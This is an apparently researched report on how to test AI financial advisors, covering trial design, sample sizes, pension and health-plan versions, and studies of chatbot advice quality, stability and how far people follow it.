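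Excluding participants suspected of looking things up can also create a new bias, because people who do so may be unusually conscientious. If the analyst removes them from the no-help group but keeps similar people in the chatbot group, the groups are no longer comparable. The main analysis should therefore keep everyone in the group the computer assigned them to, and a secondary analysis can leave out the suspected participants.

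A better safeguard is to run part of the trial in a supervised room without phones. If the group given the chatbot outperforms the group given no help by much more there than online, a likely reason is that some online participants in the no-help group secretly used a chatbot. The experimenter can also ask everyone at the end whether they used a chatbot, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay.

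Alternatively, the experimenter could let the no-help group do whatever they normally would. The trial would then measure what the advisor adds to people's existing habits. A company deciding whether to offer an advisor may care more about that, but the result will go out of date as those habits change.

### Two advisors with the same average effect

The numbers in this example are invented. Four people each put a price, in cents, on a plainly described future dollar and on an equivalent investment. One advisor, the booster, praises investing and raises everyone's price for the investment by 15 cents. Another, the tutor, finds out what each person has misunderstood.

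| Person | Anchor | Investment, before advice | After the booster | After the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85 | 40 | 55 | 76 |
| Ben | 75 | 35 | 50 | 67 |
| Carla | 70 | 75 | 90 | 72 |
| Dev | 60 | 70 | 85 | 65 |
| Average price | 72.5 | 55 | 70 | 70 |
| Average gap from anchor | | 25 | 25 | 6 |

Both advisors raise the average price from 55 to 70 cents, close to the average anchor of 72.5. But the booster moves Ana's and Ben's prices 15 cents closer to their anchors and Carla's and Dev's 15 cents further away, so the average gap stays at 25 cents. The tutor raises two prices and lowers the other two, and the average gap falls to 6 cents.

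The analyst should report the average gap and also plot each person's signed error before and after advice. The booster's plot would show everyone's errors shifting upward, while the tutor's would show errors moving toward zero from both sides.

### How many people to recruit

The number of participants needed depends on how much people differ and how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect. In Experiment B, the standard errors of average competence were 1.36 and 1.18 cents. If the 348 participants were split about evenly, their scores had a standard deviation of about 17 cents. The lesson with practice improved competence by 7.1 cents, so a reasonable aim is to detect half of that, or about 3.5 cents.

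For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 17^2}{3.5^2} \approx 370$$

Since the standard deviation is an estimate, 380 people per group is a safer target. Experiment B excluded 13% of its participants for inconsistent answers, so the experimenter should recruit about 440 people per group to keep 380. Five groups would need 2,200 people, plus another 440 to serve as human advisors. If everyone earned about $23, as in the original experiments, payments would total about $61,000.

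This calculation is for one main comparison. The natural choice is the neutral chatbot against the calculator, because most people already have a calculator. Comparing each of the other four groups with the no-help group, and adjusting for the four comparisons, raises the requirement to about 530 usable people per group.

Prices from before the advice may reduce these numbers, because the analyst can adjust for how well each person started. The reduction may not be large, though. The Birmingham analysis used each student's improvement and adjusted for their initial skills, but its standard errors still imply a standard deviation of about 18 pence.

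### Subgroups and stakes

The most important subgroups are people who undervalued the investments before the advice and people who overvalued them. A persuasive advisor should help the first group and harm the second.

The analyst needs to sort people by their performance on different questions from the ones that measure the outcome. Someone who gives an unusually bad answer by chance will probably do better next time without any help, so using the same answers for both purposes would make the advisor seem more helpful to the worst performers than it is. The Birmingham researchers avoided this by classifying students on the questions that had a single right answer.

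Subgroup comparisons need large samples. To detect a 3.5-cent difference between the chatbot's effects on two halves of the sample, the trial would need about four times as many people, or nearly 1,500 per group. The experimenter should therefore name one or two subgroups in advance and treat any other subgroup differences as hypotheses to test in later research.

Differences between subgroups may come from what people ask the advisor. *AI Financial Advice* had a representative sample write their own prompts to a model. The model recommended different shares of stocks to men and women, and the paper attributes two-thirds of that gap to differences in their prompts. Experimenters who save the prompts can check whether they explain similar gaps.

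Another common worry is that people don't try hard for $20. Ambuehl and colleagues cite evidence that raising the stakes to a month's wages or more does little to reduce cognitive biases. They also cite a survey of staff at the University of Southern California, in which 58% had spent less than an hour choosing their retirement contributions and investments. Still, higher stakes might make people question a chatbot more carefully. The experimenter can test this cheaply by telling one subgroup at the start that a random tenth of them will be paid ten times as much. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* likewise gave each participant a 10% chance of a bonus that depended on their choices.

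### A health-plan version

With insurance, the complex description gives the premium and the deductible, which is the amount a patient pays before the plan starts to contribute. The simple description gives the total cost for the year in each state of health. Suppose Plan A costs $160 a month with a $500 deductible, Plan B costs $100 a month with a $2,500 deductible, and both pay everything above the deductible:

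| Medical bills in the year | Chance | Total cost, Plan A | Total cost, Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $1,920 | $1,200 |
| $1,000 | 30% | $2,420 | $2,200 |
| $10,000 | 10% | $2,420 | $3,700 |

Plan A costs $370 more on average and $1,280 less in a very bad year, so the better plan depends on how cautious a person is. Participants state the highest monthly premium at which they would still choose Plan A over Plan B, once using the plan terms and once using the table of total costs. Both versions include the probabilities.

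An experimenter can attach real money to the decision by scaling down the costs. Each participant gets $40, the computer draws a state of health, and the participant pays one hundredth of what that year would cost them under their plan. Someone on Plan B with $10,000 in medical bills would face a cost of $3,700, so they would pay $37 and keep $3.

This works only for the financial side of a plan, because there is no equally plain way to state what it is like to lose a trusted doctor or wait for an insurer to approve a scan. A description that says "cancer" may evoke a dread that "$10,000 in bills" does not, and it is unclear which is neutral. The table is also slanted, because it gives a 10% chance as much space as a 60% chance. The experimenter can hold the doctors and approval rules fixed and try more than one clear display of the costs. If people's simple-frame prices differ between displays,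 the analyst should report a range.

Real patients also don't know their own chances of falling ill. An advisor might help by estimating them, but the laboratory version can't measure this benefit because it gives every participant the chances.

### A pension version

For a pension, the complex description gives the contribution, and the simple description gives the monthly income it will buy. Suppose an employer offers a worker who earns $4,000 a month either an extra pension contribution of 3% of pay ($120 a month) or a rise in take-home pay. The worker states the smallest rise they would accept instead of the contribution.

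To write the simple description, the experimenter has to assume a rate of return. If the worker contributes for 30 years, the fund earns 3% a year after inflation, and the worker withdraws the money over 20 years, the contributions provide about $390 a month in today's money. At 1% they provide about $230, and at 5% about $660. All three figures exclude tax and fees. If the experimenter assumed 3% and the advisor assumed 5%, the advisor would appear to make users overvalue the pension, even though future returns are unknown.

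The experimenter can avoid this by using a savings product with a guaranteed return above inflation and stating the guarantee in both descriptions. For an ordinary pension fund, showing the income under several market outcomes would be more honest, but people would then have to weigh risks and the description would no longer be simple. The form of the payout is another difficulty, because people may value "$390 a month for 20 years" and "$70,000 at retirement" differently, even though at a 3% return both describe the same savings equally clearly.

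Researchers can't wait 30 years to pay participants, so a laboratory experiment would have to use delays of weeks instead of decades. A study with realistic horizons would usually rely on hypothetical choices, but an employer could make the offer real by agreeing to carry out a few randomly selected choices.

Conversations about pensions and health also depend on what people are willing to reveal. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes research in which people rated human advisors as more competent than AI, but embarrassment could stop them from admitting mistakes to a person. They were less willing to share information when their trouble came from frivolous spending than from a medical emergency. A human advisor might therefore give worse advice only because the client left out a credit-card debt. In the pension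 and health versions, the coder should record what each client disclosed.

### Trials outside the laboratory

In everyday life, an experimenter can't stop people from using chatbots but can encourage a randomly chosen group to use one, for example by offering free access and sending reminders. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) used a related design in an online experiment with 3,793 adults, where one group had to click to get AI advice and another saw it automatically.

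Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the people without encouragement use the advisor and 55% of those with it do. The encouraged group's average gap is 1.5 cents smaller. The encouragement changed the behavior of only 25% of people, so the estimated effect on them is

$$\frac{1.5}{0.55 - 0.30} = 6 \text{ cents}$$

This estimate applies only to people who use the advisor if encouraged but otherwise wouldn't. It is valid only if the encouragement makes nobody less likely to use the advisor and affects people's decisions only through their use of it. A reminder to ask a chatbot about your pension may prompt you to think about your pension even if you never ask the chatbot. To deal with this, the experimenter can remind both groups to review their pensions and mention the advisor to only one.

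Encouragement trials need far more people. If only a quarter of the group responds to the encouragement, a 3.5-cent effect on those people becomes an average of less than 1 cent across the group, so the sample has to be 16 times as large, or about 6,000 people per group. If half the group responded, about 1,500 per group would be enough, and strengthening the encouragement is usually cheaper than recruiting more participants.

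People who seek out advice may also benefit from it more or less than others. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision whether they wanted AI help. They followed the participant's wish with a small probability and otherwise assigned help at random, so they could compare the effects of help in tasks where people wanted it and tasks where they didn't.

Chi et al. (2026) registered a longer field study in *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education*. They are adding ten custom-built chatbots to a semester-long college course and, with students' consent, linking survey answers to academic records and credit-bureau data. The credit data can show whether students later borrow less or miss fewer payments. But borrowing less is not always better, since a student might turn down a loan for a valuable degree. A field trial could add a few paired valuations to its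 surveys, including one round before students first use the chatbots.

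## How good and how stable the financial advice is

Researchers can judge an AI advisor's recommendations before anyone acts on them, either by comparing them with an outside standard or by checking whether they stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. On ordinary questions about saving and investing, recent models do fairly well on the first test and less well on the second.

### A lifetime of following the advice

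The most detailed comparison with an outside standard is *AI Financial Advice*, by the economists Taha Choukhmane, Tim de Silva, Weidong Lin and Matthew Akuzawa. They asked 1,000 US adults to write to a chatbot about their finances and kept responses from 952. Each person described their situation in one message, asked how much to spend in a second and asked how to invest in a third. The messages averaged between 27 and 43 words, and only 34% of the descriptions included a dollar amount.

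The economists then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. Each simulated year has four steps:

1. The computer gives each simulated person the messages of a real respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and changes the figures to match the simulated person's own.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into amounts to spend, keep in safe assets and invest.
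4. The computer draws pay changes, job losses and market returns, which determine the person's finances the following year.

In one case, a 26-year-old with $62,223 a year after tax and $24,380 in savings asks how to go out more without sacrificing the savings. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, automatic investments of perhaps 15–25% of pay, and a separate account for fun. The smaller model turns this advice into a yearly budget of $44,378 for spending and $17,845 for saving, with about 70% of the amount saved going into stock funds.

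The advice would correct some common problems. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. When simulated people followed the advice every year, nearly all owned stocks, and nearly all had more than $10,000 by age 30. On average they held about 65% of their wealth in stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the share declined after about age 45. This pattern broadly matches the recommendations derived from standard life-cycle models.

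GPT-5.2 also responded sensibly to what people wrote. It recommended saving rates about 10 percentage points lower when a message mentioned financial hardship, and about 4 points higher when a message mentioned the wider economy, usually as a worry about inflation or a recession.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, but the economists got similar results with a later model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Those two also have successors now, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

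### Where the advice goes wrong

The advice works poorly in bad years. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half, and following the advice meant cutting their spending by about as much, even though they had sizable savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls after a job loss, because people draw on their savings.

Retirees also spent too slowly by the standard of the life-cycle model. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a traditional rule of thumb, while almost nobody in the model withdrew so little. Peat (2026), in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, describes a University of Georgia study in which seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all recommended 4% to a fictional 67-year-old. Checking one chatbot's answer against another's may therefore just produce the same rule.

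GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance their portfolios. When stocks rose and became a larger share of a person's wealth, it usually didn't suggest bringing that share back down.

To measure how strongly the advice favours saving, the economists estimated which preferences would make it the best plan in their life-cycle model. They got a discount factor of 1.034 a year, where a value above 1 means giving the future more weight than the present. Over 40 years this compounds to about 3.8, so the advice suits someone who cares nearly four times as much about their well-being at 65 as at 25, which few people would say of themselves. The economists suggest that the AI may recommend ambitious targets because people tend to fall short of them. This could make sense for a typical user, but anyone who followed the advice exactly would save too much.

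AI advisors can also be criticized for choosing safer portfolios than human professionals do. In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) had 190 private-banking advisors in Western Europe choose one of seven portfolios, numbered from safest to riskiest, for each of ten fictional clients. The professionals' average choice was 3.68. When the prompt contained no details about a human advisor, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower. Each step down the scale lowers expected return by about one percentage point a year.

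But the professionals are a questionable standard. They worked mainly with very wealthy people, and they tended to give clients portfolios that resembled the professionals' own. Also, a client who would rather avoid the risk is not worse off with a lower expected return.

### How much depends on the question

Some of GPT-5.2's faults come from the way people ask. *AI Financial Advice* also tested a structured prompt that gave the person's exact finances and assumptions about returns, taxes and Social Security, and told the model to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. With this prompt, people's spending fell less after a job loss, and retirees used more of their savings. The estimated discount factor fell to 0.99, which is much more plausible, but the model still didn't recommend rebalancing.

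Supplying the financial details that people left out explains little of the improvement. When the economists added full financial details to people's own messages, the spending cut after a job loss barely changed, and the share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell only from 98.3% to 92.4%. The improvement apparently came from the instruction to plan over a lifetime or from the assumptions about the economy. Most people wouldn't think to include either, but a company could add both to every conversation automatically.

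Different groups of people also wrote messages that led to different advice. The economists repeated the simulation using messages from one group at a time, while keeping everyone's pay, job losses and market returns the same:

| Messages from | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got any of five financial literacy questions wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | 1.6 points less in stocks |
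| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | 4.3% less accumulated saving |
| Women | Men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | 2.9 points less in stocks |

Lower wealth does not necessarily mean worse advice. If the women who wrote the messages were more cautious than the men, a smaller share in stocks might suit them.

That defence doesn't work when two people send the same message and get different advice. To test for this, the economists took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The recommended share in diversified stock funds was 1.50 points lower for women's messages labelled as a woman's than for men's messages labelled as a man's. About two-thirds of the difference (0.96 points) came from what women and men wrote, and the other third (0.54 points) came from the label alone.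 These figures describe one year's investment advice, so they can't be used to split the $60,000 wealth gap in the same way.

Labels for race had almost no effect on the recommended investments. However, Peat reports that in the University of Georgia study, ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds to women and African Americans than to white men in otherwise identical situations. Some of these differences may be random, but race could affect how much cash a model recommends even if it doesn't affect which stocks the model recommends.

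### Framing invariance for the advisor

An advisor should recommend the same thing however the same options are described. A test of this has to allow for the ordinary randomness in a model's answers. *AI Financial Advice* repeated each request five times and found a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points in the recommended share in stocks and $3,220 in recommended annual spending. Only a small part of this variation came from the step that converts text into numbers.

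In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models 16 questions that psychologists and economists had used to reveal human biases, repeating each question 100 times. One pair of questions came from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first question, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both are choices between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain sum in the first and gamble in the second.

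Six of the questions tested preferences, like this pair, and ten tested beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The table covers the best model that each of four companies offered when the researchers chose their sample, and shows how many questions of each kind it usually answered in the way described:

| Model | Same bias as most people, out of 6 preference questions | Rational answer, out of 10 belief questions |
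|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models were more rational about beliefs than smaller or older ones, but less rational about preferences. The models were inconsistent even though each prompt contained both versions of a question and the models could compare the two.

Simple instructions didn't help much. Telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs. On three questions about risk, rational answers became less common when Bini and colleagues added a summary of the relevant human biases and told the models to avoid them.

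All twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them, so the results are weak evidence about current models. However, somewhat newer models show a similar contrast between beliefs and choices.

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested eight versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. In each round, the model chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that gained or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of a gain and a bad one had a 25% chance. The model didn't know which kind it had, but could learn from the payouts over six rounds. If $p$ is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payout is

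$$10p - 5$$

This is more than $3 only if $p$ is above 0.8. If $p$ starts at 0.5, one gain raises it to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.9. An investor who wants the highest average payout should therefore wait for two gains before choosing the stock.

Before each choice, the models were shown an image, such as a crying basketball player or a happy man beside a pile of money, and described what it brought to mind. The instructions stated that the image had nothing to do with the investment. Even so, the models chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the most negative images and about 52% of the time after the most positive. Zheng sorted the images into ten groups by mood and found that the chance of choosing the stock rose by 1.68 percentage points with each step towards a more positive group. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get an effect of 16.8 points, but the first and last groups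 are only nine steps apart, so the effect should be about 15 points.

The models' stated probability that the stock was good hardly changed with the images and stayed close to the correct value. An evaluator who checked only the models' forecasts would miss the problem.

The order of the questions may explain part of the contrast. The models chose immediately after describing the image, but gave their probabilities at the end of the round, after seeing the payout. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the image, the image affected it slightly too. The models were also choosing for themselves with imaginary money, and might be more careful when advising a client. OpenAI has since replaced all three families of models, and the effect was weaker in GPT-5.4 than in the older two.

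### One client, two answers

A change in irrelevant context should not affect advice. It is harder to say how an advisor should respond when a client gives a different answer to the same question. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines this using a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The question had four possible answers, and 41% of households chose a different one the second time.

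In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues gave seven models the profiles of 800 of these households. They presented each household twice, with the same age, income and wealth but with the risk answer from a different year. The table shows how far the recommended share in stocks moved, in percentage points:

| Model | All households | Households that changed their answer | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
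| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

These models are newer than those in the other studies. They gave nearly the same advice when the prompt was identical, so randomness explains little of the change in advice. Advice changed most for households under 40, by an average of 20.4 points, compared with 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. This was partly because younger people changed their answers more often.

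Some of the households may really have become more or less cautious, especially since the 2008 financial crisis happened between the two surveys. But the models' advice changed about as much in a second test, which used answers 171 people in Germany and Switzerland gave six months apart, with no crisis in between.

Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much an advisor should respond if part of each answer is noise. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the answer, measured by the correlation between the two surveys, and let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and the other facts predict. When an answer changes, the advisor should adjust its estimate of the client's attitude by only a fraction of the change:

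$$\lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2} = \frac{0.47 - 0.21}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.33$$

By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. This result assumes that every change of answer is noise, and it also depends on how each model would respond to an answer it treated as fully reliable. If the reliability were 0.8 instead of 0.47, the advice would have moved 1.1 to 1.5 times as much as it should have.

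Warning the models that the answers are unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also led them to override cautious clients. With the warning, the models told people who had said they would take no financial risk to hold an average of 22% in stocks, compared with 4% without it.

A clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, the advisor asked clients about the change in their answer before recommending anything. When the client explained that the new answer was a mistake, the average movement in the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed the change, the advice moved slightly more than it had without the question. Real clients will often reply less clearly than the scripted ones did.

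### Why a good average is not enough

An advisor whose recommendations are good on average can still make a user less consistent. In the earlier example, someone has $10 to divide between two accounts. If the advisor always recommends an even split, the user gets a perfect efficiency index. If it instead recommends putting 20% of the money in the first account in round 1 and 80% in round 2, the average is still an even split, but at prices of (1, 2) and then (2, 1) the user buys (2, 4) and then (4, 2). These are the same conflicting choices as before, and the index falls to 0.8.

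At those prices, two shares on opposite sides of an even split conflict only if they are more than 33 points apart. The efficiency index could therefore miss much of the ordinary variation in GPT-5.2's advice. The two-price measure is more sensitive. Suppose that several people each value "$20 in 36 days" at $15 but would offer $13 for the equivalent investment without help. An advisor tells half of them to pay $11 and the other half $19, and they all follow its advice. The average recommendation is $15, which matches their valuation, but the gap between each person's offer and valuation has grown from $2 to $4. If every price from $0 to $20 is equally likely, each person's expected loss rises from 10 cents to 40 cents.

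More generally, if $a$ is the recommended price and $r_s$ is what the investment is worth to the person, the average squared error has two parts:

$$E[(a-r_s)^2] = (E[a]-r_s)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(a)$$

The error in a single recommendation combines the error in the average recommendation with the advisor's instability. An evaluator who averages many answers before comparing them with the benchmark measures only the first, but a user who asks once is exposed to both.

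Stable advice can also be wrong for the individual. Suppose two clients both say they are willing to take an average amount of risk. One is 30 and saving for retirement, while the other is 58 and needs the money for a house in two years. If 70% in stocks would suit the first and 20% the second, an advisor that always recommends 45% to both is right on average but off by 25 percentage points for each client.

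*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) found signs of this problem in GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4, all of which OpenAI has since replaced. Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied almost independently, and asked each AI model to build every client a portfolio from 20 products. They then trained statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' details. For most of the AI models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income mattered very little. The full-sized GPT-5.4 drew on a wider range of details.

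Ross and Lo acknowledge that no single portfolio is correct for a given client, so their results can't show how wrong any particular recommendation was. They argue that advice that depends almost entirely on one answer is still unsuitable, because a client's age, income and need for cash should affect it too. Letting the models search the web improved diversification, but in all three versions of GPT-5.4 it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

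## What people do with AI advice on investing and retirement

The simulated people in *AI Financial Advice* followed the chatbot's recommendations exactly every year. Real people may follow all, some or none of the advice they get. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) classified people's conversations with AI about money and found that they overwhelmingly used it to inform or shape their own decisions. Almost nobody handed over a financial decision, and the tasks people did have AI carry out were nearly always budgeting or tracking expenses.

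The effect of advice depends on how closely people follow it. But a researcher who measures only that will give the same score to users who follow good advice and users who follow bad advice.

### Advice at a savings bank

The closest thing to a field test of AI investment advice took place at one of Germany's largest savings banks, although the AI was not a chatbot. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained a neural network on past loans from a platform where private investors lend to individuals. The network used seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the loan's purpose, to predict whether the borrower would default. It was right 73% of the time. It gave each loan a risk rating and recommended whether to invest.

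Twenty-seven bankers then judged ten loans each, before and after seeing the network's risk ratings. Their final recommendations matched the network's in 70% of cases. For each loan, the researchers used the bankers' most common final recommendation as the joint advice of a banker and the AI.

In autumn 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers in two branches, and the analysis covers 130 of them. For each of ten loans, each customer had €100 to invest or keep, and decided once before receiving advice and once after. At least a tenth of the customers would have one of their decisions carried out with real money. The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. The first received advice from an AI. The second received joint advice from a banker and an AI, and was told that both were involved. The third received the same joint advice but was told only about the banker.

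On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. It was larger for riskier loans (21 points) and too small to distinguish from chance for safer ones. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as closely as those who also heard about the AI.

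Yang and colleagues report that the banker's involvement also increased customers' "material welfare", by which they mean the payoff from their final decisions. They put the increase at 45%, but this figure is easy to misread, because it comes from an analysis of

$$\ln(\text{payoff} + 1)$$

which gives a lot of weight to payoffs near zero. Suppose a bad loan leaves the customer with nothing. That outcome counts as 0, while keeping the €100 counts as about 4.6. If a banker's involvement prevented 8 such losses in every 100 decisions, the average would rise by 0.37, which is the effect the researchers found and which they convert to 45%. But the average payoff would rise by only €8 for every €100.

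A rough estimate also suggests a modest gain. Both sources of advice were right on seven of the ten loans. If customers followed the advice in 15.5 more decisions per 100, and it was right in 70% of those, they would improve about 11 decisions and worsen about 5.

Payoffs are a standard independent of the advice, so this experiment measures more than whether customers followed it. But payoffs depend partly on luck and don't reflect what customers want. A cautious customer who turned down a recommended loan scored badly if the borrower repaid it, even if the loan was riskier than the customer wanted. The benefit also depended on the advice being mostly right. If it had been right about only three loans in ten, following it more closely would have cost customers money. Yang and colleagues also warn against expecting the same benefit where the AI is unreliable.

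In 2024, they ran an online version in which everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. The 87 people in the analysis still followed it slightly more often when a banker was involved (71% against 65%). The raw difference could be due to chance, but it became clearer after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Expectations about accuracy didn't explain it. The researchers attribute it mainly to emotional trust, which makes people feel comfortable relying on an advisor.

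*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) compared an extroverted AI advisor with a conscientious one and found that personality could lead people to trust an advisor more even when its advice was worse. An evaluator who judged the advisors by trust or compliance would then choose the worse one.

### What robo-advice changed

Before chatbots, most research on automated advice concerned robo-advisors. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its clients. The tool calculated a portfolio that balanced risk and return, and the client could make all the necessary trades with one click.

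The effect of the advice depended on how many stocks the client had held before. Clients who had held fewer than five spread their money more widely, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Clients who had held more than ten traded more afterwards and paid more in fees, but their average performance did not improve.

People who choose to use such a tool may already be planning to change their investments. To account for this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up, and found similar results. This comparison is weaker than a randomized experiment because the first group had also agreed to try the tool.

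The tool also reduced some biases, such as the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Part of the reduction probably came from the tool choosing many of the trades, so it doesn't show that clients learned to avoid the bias themselves.

The results are reasonable evidence that clients with very few stocks made better decisions. Holding only three stocks exposes investors to risk they could avoid without giving up expected return, and hardly anybody wants that kind of risk. For clients who were already diversified, the results mainly show that they became more active.

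Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, examined who gains when robo-advisors become available to people with less money. In 2015 Wealthfront, an American robo-advisor, cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500. The share of its new clients from the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution (households with between $1,000 and $42,000) roughly doubled, from about 15% to 31%. Before the change, most new clients from this group invested exactly the $5,000 minimum, which suggests that many would have preferred to invest less. The poorest fifth of households still didn't join.

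Reher and Sokolinski calculated that the lower minimum was worth 0.8% of lifetime consumption to the new clients. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, that is like having an extra $320 a year. The gain was larger for people over 55 (1.7%) than for those under 35 (0.6%), because many younger people would eventually have saved enough to meet the old minimum. Most of the benefit came from better diversification and from exposure to sources of return other than the stock market, particularly bonds.

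This gain is an estimate from a life-cycle model that compares Wealthfront's portfolios with the ones investors put together themselves, so it depends on the preferences and returns the model assumes. Joining is some evidence that people wanted the service, but not that they understood it. Compliance is hardly relevant, because Wealthfront clients have no individual recommendations to accept or reject.

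Later work has found similar benefits, along with more trading. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus in which robo-advice improved diversification and returns relative to risk, again mostly for investors who had been poorly diversified. It also cites research by Milo Bianchi and Marie Brière on employee savings plans where people could ignore the robo-advisor's recommendations. Robo-advice led these savers to pay more attention to their investments and to trade more.

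### Two recommendations for one pension

Choi and colleagues measured how far people follow a general-purpose AI model by giving similar people opposite advice. Their participants were 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who chose the investments in their workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change the allocation. A simulation of each final portfolio determined a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won, so both risk and return affected the bonus.

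The experiment took place in spring 2024. GPT-4 Turbo had recommended an aggressive portfolio with 60% in high-risk products, while GPT-4o, given the same information, had recommended a conservative one with 20%. The researchers randomly chose which recommendation each participant saw, and half the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but this matters little because the experiment tests how people respond to two fixed portfolios.

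To measure the response, the researchers placed every portfolio on a scale between the two recommendations. Let $p$ be the list of shares in a person's portfolio, $r^A$ the aggressive recommendation and $r^C$ the conservative one. The portfolio's position is

$$a(p) = \frac{(r^A - r^C)\cdot(p - r^C)}{\lVert r^A - r^C\rVert^2}$$

The conservative recommendation scores 0, the aggressive one scores 1, and an equal mixture of the two scores 0.5. After adjusting for where people started, the group that saw the aggressive portfolio ended up 0.37 higher than the group that saw the conservative one, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations showed up in people's choices, with a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points.

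| Aggressive compared with conservative | Difference between recommendations | Difference between final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Share in high-risk products | +40 points | +13.7 points |
| Share in low-risk products | −20 points | −7.7 points |
| Expected annual return | +3.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | +6.3 points | +2.1 points |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 |

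Most people followed the advice only partway. After seeing it, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. On average, they made about half the recommended change. They moved about as far towards the aggressive portfolio as towards the conservative one. The estimated response was 41% when the advice came with reasons and 32% when it didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

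These figures measure how far people moved towards the advice. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so it wasn't matched to each person's needs. Suppose a worker has 40% in high-risk products and would still choose 40% after full consideration. If the worker moves halfway towards the advice, the aggressive recommendation raises the share to 50% and the conservative one lowers it to 30%. Either way, the worker ends up 10 points from the portfolio that suits them. Another worker who starts at 40% but would choose 55% after full consideration would benefit from the aggressive advice, but the figures would show the same 10-point increase.

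Choi and colleagues also calculated each portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which measures return for the risk taken by dividing the expected return above that of a safe investment by the portfolio's volatility. The two groups' final portfolios did not differ detectably on this measure. Across both groups combined, the ratio rose slightly after the advice, but only if the products' returns were assumed to be uncorrelated. When the researchers assumed a modest correlation of 0.2 between every pair of products, the improvement disappeared and the ranking of the two recommendations by Sharpe ratio reversed.

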